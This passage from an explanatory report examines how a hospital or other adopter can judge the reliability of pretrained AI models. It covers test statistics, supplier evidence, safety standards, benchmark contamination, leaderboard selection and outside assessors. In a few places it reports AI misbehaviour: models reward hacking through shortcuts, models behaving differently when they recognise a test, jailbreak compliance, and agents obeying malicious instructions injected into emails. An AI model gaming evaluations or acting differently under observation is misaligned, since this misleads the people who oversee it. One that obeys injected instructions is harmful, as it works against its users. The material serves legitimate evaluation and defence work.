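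Butler and Finelli also considered a common shortcut, in which engineers record how the failure rate falls as they remove faults and then extrapolate. They applied it to data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% after a few corrections. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to find and remove 23 faults to reach the goal, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults show up before rare ones, so each further improvement takes longer than the last.

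Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after watching a system run without failure. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge and the system has run for t₀ hours, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of working for another 1,000. Someone who claims an even chance of a million hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test must have believed roughly that before the test.

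That belief would have to come from somewhere else, and Littlewood and Strigini show that a supplier's good record contributes little to it. After n successes in n attempts, an observer with no prior knowledge should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer's last ten models all met a safety requirement, this formula gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one won't. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test helps, but not dramatically.

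There are two good objections to this pessimism. First, some complex software has proved extremely reliable, including American telephone exchanges that were reportedly out of service for no more than three minutes a year. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but the evidence came from many copies in use, after people had already begun to depend on them. Second, popular pretrained models could build up experience much faster, provided that users notice and report errors and the developer doesn't keep changing the model.

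The other objection is that software tests can often run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 1.3. A dosing adviser is much closer to this case than a flight control system is. But someone also has to know the right answer to each test question. If a pharmacist needs five minutes per question, 3,000 questions take 250 hours and three billion take 250 million hours.

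These arguments imply that testing can support a failure limit of 1 in 1,000 but falls far short of supporting one in a billion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. If a use is safe only when the model itself fails less than once in a billion hours, no test by the supplier or the adopter can justify it. The adopter has to drop the use or redesign it so that safety depends less on the model.

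### Counting a supplier's tests at a discount

Even 250 hours of a pharmacist's time is a lot for one use of one model, so the hospital has good reason to ask whether the supplier's tests can replace some of its own. Suppose the supplier reports testing the model on 10,000 dosing cases without a dangerous error. Taken at face value, that is more than three times as many cases as the hospital needs. If the supplier tested the same model on similar patients, ignoring the results altogether would be wasteful.

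A statistical method called the power prior gives earlier data partial weight by raising its likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. For 10,000 failure-free cases the likelihood is (1 − p)^10,000, and with a weight of 0.1 it becomes (1 − p)^1,000, so the supplier's 10,000 cases count as 1,000 of the hospital's own. The hospital then has 1,995 cases left to run, or about 2,000, and saves 83 hours of work.

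The discount applies to failures as well as successes. If the supplier's 10,000 cases include five dangerous errors, the model seems to be within the limit, but the results barely reduce the testing the hospital has to do. At a weight of 0.1, they count as half a failure in 1,000 cases. If the hospital starts with no view about the failure rate, it still has to run about 2,900 cases without a dangerous error, so the supplier's results spare it fewer than 100 cases. If the supplier found ten errors, the hospital has to run about 3,740 error-free cases, more than it would need without the supplier's results.

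No formula produces the weight itself. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two sources of error in arguing from one product to another: the sample may be unrepresentative of the products it came from, and the new product may not belong with them at all. They add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They were also unable to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The weight is therefore a judgement, though the hospital can base it on facts:

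- The supplier tested the same version in the same configuration.
- The patients, drugs and wording of the questions resemble the hospital's.
- "Failure" means the same thing to both, and the supplier reports every case it ran.
- The model did not see the test cases during training.
- Someone with no stake in the result scored the answers, or at least rechecked a sample.

The hospital could get more direct support by running 300 of its own cases and checking whether the model does about as well as the supplier reported. Dangerous errors will probably be too rare to compare, because a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would most likely get through 300 cases without one. Smaller errors, such as a badly rounded dose, are more common and may show whether the supplier's results apply at the hospital. If the model makes these errors at three times the rate the supplier reported, the supplier's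 results should be given little weight.

Some defects leave a supplier's test results with no weight as evidence. If the supplier tested a different model, or counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions when the hospital cares about dangerous doses, the results don't measure what the hospital needs to know. Results also carry no weight if the supplier picked the cases because the model had passed them. A famous assessor or an enormous number of cases can't make up for these defects.

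With enough cases, supplied evidence can meet the whole requirement even at a low weight. A million tests at a weight of 0.01 count as 10,000, which would leave the hospital with no testing of its own to do. Even the original 10,000 would be enough on their own at a weight of 0.3. A sensible hospital would therefore also cap supplied evidence, perhaps at half of the total, and set both the weight and the cap before seeing the results.

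The method also doesn't handle all-or-nothing doubts well. If there is a one in ten chance that the supplier tested a different version of the model, another million tests by the supplier won't reduce that chance, but checking the version will.

### How safety engineers treat bought-in components

Engineers dealt with components of uncertain quality long before pretrained models existed. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has a category called software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. As quoted by IMDRF, it covers software that is "already developed and generally available" but was not written for the medical device, as well as older software without adequate development records. The device maker has to specify what the component must do, identify the exact version, review the published list of known faults and include possible failures in its risk analysis.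 These requirements put the burden of proof on the maker, who is presumed to know little about how the component was developed.

Regulators have begun to apply this approach to pretrained models. In its draft, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) advises device makers who use general-purpose models to follow good practice for software of unknown provenance (SOUP), and to consider how gaps in their information about the models could affect safety. It also notes that developers typically have not trained these models on data that represent the patients or the clinical use.

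St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development* that the usual controls for SOUP (software of unknown provenance) don't cover risks such as bias in the training data. A fault list helps when a fault is a specific mistake in the code, but it is hard to imagine a complete list of the questions that a language model gets wrong. In October 2025, the researchers gave a short quiz to 44 people at a conference on medical device security. Only 34% identified a pretrained model as SOUP, while 43% chose "AI component". The survey was tiny, but it suggests that some companies may not apply even the existing rules. Where the supplier won't disclose its training data, the researchers recommend testing for the worst case. For a dosing model, this could mean assuming that the training data included no records of newborns.

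ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, has a procedure that suits pretrained models rather well. It lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a part designed without a particular car in mind. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car and the safety requirements, and shows that the part meets those requirements if the assumptions hold. The carmaker then checks each assumption against the real vehicle. If one is wrong, someone has to change the part or the car, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

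A language model's developer could do the same, stating for example that it assumes adult patients, questions in English and a pharmacist who reads every answer. A model card may contain a few such assumptions, but rarely in a form that an adopter could check one by one. The hospital can still write the list itself and ask the supplier to confirm it. The hospital then needs to test each assumption that the supplier won't confirm.

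The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) addresses the division of labour between software developers and device manufacturers most directly. A manufacturer that uses off-the-shelf software generally gives up control over how the software is developed but "still bears the responsibility" for the device's safe performance. The manufacturer should test the device with the exact version of the software it will use, or with each version if it allows several. The developer's tests may count, but only alongside the manufacturer's own tests of the software for that particular device.

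For software that could cause death or serious injury, the FDA also wants assurance that the developer's methods were adequate. A developer that doesn't want to share its secrets with customers can send the details to the agency in a confidential master file. If no such assurance is possible and the remaining risk is unacceptable, the FDA says the software may not be appropriate for the device. The agency first issued this guidance in 1999 and gives operating systems and printer libraries as examples. The same reasoning applies to language models, but the guidance doesn't help with choosing test cases for them.

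Standards bodies are filling some of the gaps. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs. The ISO draft has parts on setting thresholds, deriving safety requirements and choosing protective designs, so it gets from harm to required performance in much the same way as the hospital's calculation. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the framework to software that detects objects on the road.

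Medical standards are further behind on language models. ISO (2026) published guidance in June 2026 on managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices, but it excludes large language models and generative AI. A second edition of IEC 62304, which adds a life cycle for AI, reached the final-draft stage in May 2026, according to Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*. It was still a draft in October, and IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) notes that manufacturers can't yet claim conformity with it. Neither document would yet cover the hospital's dosing adviser.

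### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case can combine these different kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as a structured argument that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and other safety-critical industries later adopted them.

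*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates for AI safety cases, which it divides into claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. The hospital's main claim might be that dosing advice will seriously injure at most one patient in ten years. This depends on three smaller claims: the model makes a dangerous error at most once in 1,000 cases, pharmacists miss at most a tenth of these errors, and at most one missed error in twenty causes a serious injury. The supplier's discounted tests support only the claim about the model's error rate. When all the documents are in one approval file, it is easy to overlook that these tests provide no evidence about the pharmacists.

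Lee and colleagues note that a developer may update a pretrained model outside the system owner's control, whereas a traditional safety case assumes that the approved configuration stays fixed. If the hospital's model changes, the existing evidence about its error rate no longer applies. The evidence about the pharmacists may still hold, unless the new model's mistakes are harder to spot.

Much recent work on AI safety cases concerns the most advanced models and dangers such as cyberattacks. Adopters of ordinary pretrained components will find useful templates there, but they have to supply the failure rates and evidence for their own use.

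### Limits and backups around the model

The hospital can make a model's failures less dangerous instead of proving that it almost never fails. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that an AI system controls. For drug doses, this could be a short program that looks up the maximum dose for the drug and the patient's weight and blocks anything higher. Engineers can test such a program far more thoroughly than a language model. It will block a tenfold overdose, but not a plausible dose of the wrong drug.

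If the program blocks 80% of the model's dangerous errors, the model can make one such error per 200 cases and only one per 1,000 cases will get through. The hospital would then need to test the model on 598 cases without a dangerous error, instead of 2,995, and would also need evidence that the program blocks 80% of such errors.

This calculation can mislead, however, because the program blocks the crudest errors, which pharmacists would probably have caught anyway. Suppose that pharmacists working alone catch 90 of 100 dangerous errors, including all 80 that the program blocks. With the program in place, 20 errors reach the pharmacists, and they still miss 10. Their miss rate has risen from 10% to 50%, and patients are no safer than before. The hospital can detect this only by testing the program and the pharmacists together.

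Using a second AI model as a backup raises the same difficulty. If each of two models fails once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail on the same case only once in a million. But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that 1% of cases are hard, and that each model fails on a tenth of these and never on the rest. Suppose also that neither model's result on a given case affects the other's. Each model still fails once in 1,000 cases overall, but both fail on one hard case in a hundred. That is one case in 10,000, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent across all cases.

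Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect for conventional software, and experiments support it. In the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli summarise, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini nevertheless find clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability to some extent. The benefit is likely to be smaller when both models come from the same base model, because they share much of their training data and may have learned the same wrong dose. Different instructions or some further training may change how the two models express themselves without correcting that error. The same caution applies when a company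 uses one copy of a model to check another's answers.

A long test without a joint failure can be misleading. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of two versions of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so if they were independent they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, a tester who watched them for 100 years would most likely still see no joint failure. The rule of three also applies to pairs of models. To show that both fail on no more than one case in a million, the hospital would need about three million cases without a joint failure.

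A backup is less likely to repeat the model's mistakes if it works in a different way, such as the table of maximum doses or a pharmacist who calculates the dose before seeing the model's answer. If the hospital prefers a second AI model, it should ask both suppliers which base model they started from. If either can't or won't answer, it is safest to assume that the two models will fail on the same cases.

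## Judging the scores and reports that others supply

To justify counting a supplier's 10,000 dosing cases as only 1,000 of its own, a hospital needs to know how the supplier ran the test. Suppose the supplier advertises that its model "answers 92% of dosing questions correctly". Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking three questions that nobody can answer from that percentage alone: what exactly the developer is claiming, what it tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim.

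### Six questions about a test result

The hospital should first ask which configuration the supplier tested. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that prompt formats, settings and the software around a model are part of what a test measures. Changing them can have a large effect on the results. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute raised the number of tokens (fragments of words) a model could use in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million, and performance improved by up to 59%. It was still improving at the highest limit. If a hospital limits how long the model may reason to save money, it should therefore expect a lower score than a supplier that set no limit.

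OpenAI recommends testing for dangerous abilities with the strongest credible setup, since a weak one can miss things the model can do. A hospital needs to know how well the model works in ordinary use, which a result from the strongest setup will usually overstate.

Judging a score also requires knowing who wrote the questions, who ran the model and who scored the answers, since these may be different organisations. If a university wrote the questions but the supplier scored the answers, the university's name on the report doesn't guarantee that the scoring was fair.

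The hospital should also check whether the test questions resemble those its doctors would ask. Questions from a pharmacy exam probably give the patient's weight and kidney function, while a doctor at the end of a night shift may leave one of them out. The hospital should also ask when the questions were first published, because the developer may have included them in its training data.

A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts the supplier allows and how it counts them. Suppose a model gets each question right in 40% of attempts. If the supplier allows five independent attempts and counts a question as correct when any of the five answers is right, the model scores 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If all five must be right, it scores 1%. A doctor who asks once will get a right answer 40% of the time. Counting the best of five can be fair for programming tasks, where software can pick out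 the answer that works, but a doctor has no such way to pick the right dose out of five.

A supplier should also state the uncertainty in its scores. If one model gets 82% right on 500 questions and another gets 80% right on a different 500, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.9 percentage points, so the second model could easily be better. The comparison is usually more precise if both models answer the same questions, provided the supplier reports how often one was right where the other was wrong.

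Finally, the hospital should ask what the supplier left out. The 92% could also come from a test of 1,000 questions in which the model refused to answer 100 and got 828 of the other 900 right. If refusals count as failures, the score is 83%. An outsider would find it harder to guess at other omissions, such as a second test on which the model did badly, or earlier versions that the supplier tested and dropped.

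### Test questions in the training data

A test is contaminated if the model's training data included the test's questions, answers or close variants of them. OpenAI also calls a test contaminated when a model with web access can look up the answers during the test.

Contamination can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions, but 30% of the test was in its training data and it gets all of those right. It scores 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60, or 72%. A better model that was not trained on any of the test and can answer 65% of new questions will rank below it.

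Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote new problems to match a popular public test in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The effect evidently varies by model, so an adopter can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

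Deleting the test questions from the training data doesn't fully prevent inflated scores. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* notes that developers often aim for good results on well-known tests and "teach to the test" with similar practice material. A model trained this way may have learned something useful, but its score will overstate how well it handles other types of questions.

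OpenAI advises assessors to prefer private or newly written tasks, and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. A hospital can do a rough version of this check by giving the model the first half of a public test question. If the model completes the question word for word, the question was almost certainly in its training data, though a failure to complete it doesn't rule that out.

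Private test questions also have drawbacks. An adopter can't judge whether they resemble its own cases, and an assessor who sends them to a developer's online service may reveal them to the developer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial at Google DeepMind that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in tests of proprietary models. In principle, such an environment can keep the questions secret from the developer and the model's weights secret from the assessor.

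### The best of many variants

A score can be too high even if the model has never seen the questions. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few large developers had privately tested many model variants there and could choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

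Chance alone can inflate the best of several scores. Suppose a developer has several variants that would each get 80% of all possible questions right, and tests each on a separate random set of 500 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The expected best of ten scores is about 1.5 standard errors above the true value, and the expected best of 27 is about two above.

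| Variants tested | Expected score of the best | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 80% |
| 5 | 82.1% | 80% |
| 10 | 82.7% | 80% |
| 27 | 83.5% | 80% |

An ordinary 95% margin of error doesn't reveal the inflation from choosing the best of 27 variants. For a score of 83.5% on 500 questions, the interval runs from about 80.2% to 86.8%, which excludes the true score of 80%. The inflation is smaller if the variants all answer the same 500 questions, because their results rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 27 exceeds the true score by about 2.5 points instead of 3.5. Using 5,000 questions instead of 500 also cuts the inflation to about a third of its size.

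Testing the winning variant again on new questions corrects this, because its expected score there is back at 80%. An adopter should ask for that second result. It can also make the same mistake itself when it chooses between products. If a hospital compares ten equally good products on 500 questions each and buys the one with the highest score, that product will probably score about 2.7 points lower on new questions.

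Singh and colleagues also showed that luck affects leaderboard scores by submitting two identical copies of one model, which received scores 17 points apart on the Arena's scale. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing model developer. The leaderboard's operators disputed some of the researchers' figures and replied that any developer could submit several variants. Letting everyone do this may make the contest fairer to developers, but it doesn't make the published scores more accurate for buyers.

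When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on the leaderboard for Llama 4 Maverick, but it had earned that place with an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when the leaderboard's operators tested it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so an adopter who asked which configuration had earned the score could have found out.

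### Faulty questions and unequal conditions

Benchmarks themselves contain mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming tasks. It had examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in the description or automatic scoring of 59% of them. Some of the scoring programs rejected correct solutions.

The 59% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the staff had picked tasks that were difficult for the model. But it amounts to 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the 500. If no honest solution could pass those tasks, a perfect programmer would score at most 84%, and a higher score would require some information about the hidden scoring rules. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Near the top of such a benchmark, a higher score may reflect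 contamination instead of skill.

Models can also exploit weaknesses in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a person would need. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.4 model at first appeared to manage tasks of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR's reviewers disqualified successes achieved through shortcuts. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says outside evaluators lack the time and access to examine this problem rigorously.

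Models' scores can't be compared fairly if the models were tested under different conditions. A supplier might run its own model with web search and several attempts, then copy a rival's score from a table of results for single attempts without search. For a fair comparison, OpenAI recommends using the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model, and either a shared set of tools or a few standard ones chosen in advance. For example, when METR added tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and tested the models again under the new conditions.

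### What developers disclose

The developer may have published few of the answers to these questions. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined the documents for 41 language model releases from 17 families. They scored each release on 24 points about pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The average score was 8.90 out of 24.

| Type of release | Number | Average score | Range |
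|---|---|---|---|
| Weights available, but little else | 27 | 5.19 | 1–10 |
| Training code and data also largely available | 14 | 16.07 | 14–18 |

None of the 41 met the requirement on train-test overlap, the amount of test material that was also in the training data. Some developers described how they had removed questions from particular benchmarks, or measured the overlap for a few. This partial work was useful, but Islam and Zaman gave no credit for it because it didn't cover all the relevant tests. An adopter still can't use the documents alone to rule out contamination.

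Only two releases adequately described the languages in their training data, so a clinic with many Cantonese-speaking patients would usually have to test a model to find out how well it handles Cantonese.

Newer models are often no better documented than their predecessors. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that disclosure fell in eleven, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek's disclosure score was 6 for three releases and then fell to 5, 4 and 3. Information can also be lost when the score stays the same. Two successive versions of OLMo, one of the best-documented families, both scored 17, but the later one added three pieces of information and dropped three others. An adopter who upgrades can't assume that the old documents still apply unless the developer says so.

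The study covers only models whose weights anyone can download. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from which the researchers took their 24 points, also covers companies that sell access online. In the 2025 edition, by Wan and colleagues, companies averaged about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because some of the criteria had changed. Training data and computing power remained among the least documented subjects.

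### Confirming the developer's tests or running new ones

When the documents give little detail, an outside assessor may be able to check the developer's tests or run its own. The results of each support different conclusions.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) has examples of both. Before releasing its gpt-oss models for download, OpenAI trained them further to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. It asked outside experts to review its methods and results, because few organisations have the equipment to repeat such experiments. The experts' recommendations changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. For GPT-5, by contrast, outside organisations used their own methods to test abilities such as hacking and planning laboratory work.

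A review can catch errors in method or arithmetic, and it may be the only practical option if the original test was very expensive. It is less likely to catch an error that the reviewer inherits from the developer. Suppose the answer key for the 10,000 dosing cases gives the wrong maximum dose for one drug. An assessor who reruns the cases with the same key will reproduce the supplier's score without noticing the error. Testing the model on 500 new cases written by pharmacists elsewhere would give a less precise error rate but would be much more likely to expose the mistake.

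### Who pays, chooses and publishes

An adopter also has to judge the assessor. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the payment. Even when payment does not depend on the results, an assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid annoying the client. This reason is stronger if the assessor does other business with the company, because an unwelcome finding could then cost it more than the fee for one report.

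The developer can also shape the result by choosing what is assessed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the priorities and principles that OpenAI published in September 2026. OpenAI names four areas for assessment, including whether its safety arguments hold up and whether its safeguards withstand attack. It wants assessors to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. But if an assessor works only in areas the developer has named, a clean report is no evidence about other areas, even if the assessor was completely free to choose its methods.

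Limited access restricts what an assessor can find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

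The right to publish can matter even more. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several critical organisations did publish reports. But readers of those reports couldn't know whether others had gone unpublished, which is the same problem as with the 27 variants.

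In September 2026, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter on assessors who work inside AI companies. That November, OpenAI announced the first such assessments in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the four organisations taking part, published its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

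| | Conditions of the AI Evaluator Forum | Terms of the Transluce pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Money | No payment that depends on findings, and no other significant business with the company | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| People | Assessors not owned or governed by AI companies | OpenAI approves the staff who work on site |
| Access | As much as senior employees who do similar assessments | Six weeks with selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
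| Publication | Assessor has editorial control; redactions only for limited reasons and a limited time | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
| Conflict | Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Disputes can go to executives and a board committee |

The pilot comes close to meeting the Forum's conditions on money but falls well short on access. Transluce says it will not have access comparable to an employee's, although it can publicly report which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to staff and that none could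 read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The terms also vary among the four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes an assurance from Apollo Research, another assessor, that OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An adopter should therefore read the terms of each assessment, because "embedded assessor" covers different relationships.

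OpenAI's principles would also give a company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. That is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but until publication, adopters would be using the model without knowing about the flaw. A hospital could ask its supplier to warn it confidentially during that time.

Better terms don't guarantee useful results. An assessor could read every document and still lack a test that answers the adopter's question, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* suggests. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of assessments could do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Similarly, if a hospital's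 purchasing rules require an outside assessment without specifying its subject, a supplier can satisfy them with a report that covers only hacking.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Outside scrutiny of the largest developers is about to become more formal. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed commitments with the US government, known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

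The accord isn't binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor. The companies are also supposed to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so a supplier that advertises an "externally audited" model in January 2027 may mean only that its developer has hired an auditor. The adopter should ask for the auditor's report and check which standard the auditor applied.

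### Whether companies act on outside findings

An assessment protects adopters only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, containing 1,120 findings about leading models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings that might point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety policies, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

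The researchers counted only measures that a company had publicly described and attributed to the finding, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. A developer that quietly fixed a flaw would count as not having responded, so the true rate of inaction is at most 86%. But if the developer never announced a fix, an adopter doesn't know whether one exists or which version has it.

Governments rarely intervened. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but binding action in only one case. An adopter should therefore search for published findings about its model and ask the supplier what it changed in response. If the supplier names a fix, the adopter can repeat the relevant test on the new version. It is also useful to learn that the supplier has never heard of the finding.

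### What one government report can establish

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests AI models for the government. Its September 2025 report, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Anyone can download the DeepSeek models, so DeepSeek couldn't restrict access or block publication.

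The evaluation tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The evaluation also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task.

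These results are useful to a company that runs R1-0528. If it plans to let the model read incoming email and act on it, it should assume that the model will follow some of the instructions a stranger puts in a message. It could choose another model, or require a person's approval before the agent sends money or deletes files. The gap between 94% and 8% is far too wide to be explained by a few unlucky questions.

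The factor of 12 is harder to use because it is a ratio, not a failure rate. The DeepSeek agents would have followed 12 malicious instructions in 100 if the American agents followed one in 100, but only 12 in 10,000 if the American agents followed one in 10,000. To calculate its risk, a company needs to know the underlying counts and how often such instructions will reach its own agent.

The results don't automatically apply to other models either. DeepSeek has since released newer ones, which may be better or worse. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, which Alibaba developed, and the fact that Alibaba and DeepSeek are both Chinese is no evidence of how Qwen would have done. Even a company that uses R1-0528 may have retrained it or put filters in front of it, either of which could change the results.

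CAISI has no stake in DeepSeek's sales, but it isn't entirely disinterested. It belongs to a department that promotes American industry, and the Secretary of Commerce used the publication to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This is a reason to look closely at which American models and tests CAISI chose, but not to dismiss its measurements, since others can download the same weights and try to repeat them.

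A company can also repeat a small part of the testing on its own configuration. It could put malicious instructions into 50 test emails of different kinds and count how many its agent follows. If the agent follows 30, the company's filters don't protect it, whatever its supplier says. If the agent follows none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6% on how often it would follow attacks like those in the test. That result is encouraging, but a 6% failure rate would be too high for an agent that reads thousands of messages from strangers.

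## Checking that the model in use is the model that was tested

A company's copy of R1-0528 may behave differently from the one CAISI tested because of retraining or filters, or because the host compressed the model, ran it with different software or swapped in a newer version under the same name. The published results may then be accurate for the model CAISI tested but not for the one the company uses.

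### How a model changes under the same name

Hosts compress models to save memory and money, usually by storing the weights at lower precision. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), compression generally weakens a model's safety behaviour, though moderate compression sometimes leaves it intact or makes refusals more common.

An average can also hide changes in a model's behavior. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested models on 320 harmful requests each, with and without compressing the working memory they use during a conversation. Mixtral-8x7B refused 120 requests at full precision and 123 with its memory compressed to 4 bits, so it seemed slightly safer. But with compression, it complied with 19 requests that it had refused before and refused 22 that it had not refused before.

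Retraining a model for a specialized field (fine-tuning) can affect properties that nobody meant to change. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they were built from. Safety improved in one family, UltraMedical, and got worse in three others. A likely reason for the declines is that training on clinical questions rewards a model for answering, which can make it less likely to refuse. A hospital that buys a medical version of a well-tested model therefore can't assume that the original safety results apply to that version.

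The software that runs a model can change its answers, even when the weights are identical. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on the same type of processor with the same prompts and settings, and changed only this software. A small DeepSeek reasoning model solved 78.5% of grade-school maths problems with the reference software and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. The two setups gave different answers to 27% of the problems. For three of the other models, scores on the same test stayed within 0.4 points whichever program ran them, so the size of the effect is hard to predict.

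A filter can make a good model fail at one task. If a host blocks all text about overdoses, a dosing adviser built on the model can't help with paracetamol poisoning, even if the model would have answered correctly without the filter.

Online services add another difficulty because each host makes its own choices and can change them overnight. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts of the same named model differed in speed, error handling and context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A hospital that moves to a host with a shorter limit may lose the end of a long patient record. The researchers work for a company that routes requests among hosts, so they have a commercial interest in such differences, but a hospital can easily check the length limit itself.

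### When the supplier tests a version that nobody else can use

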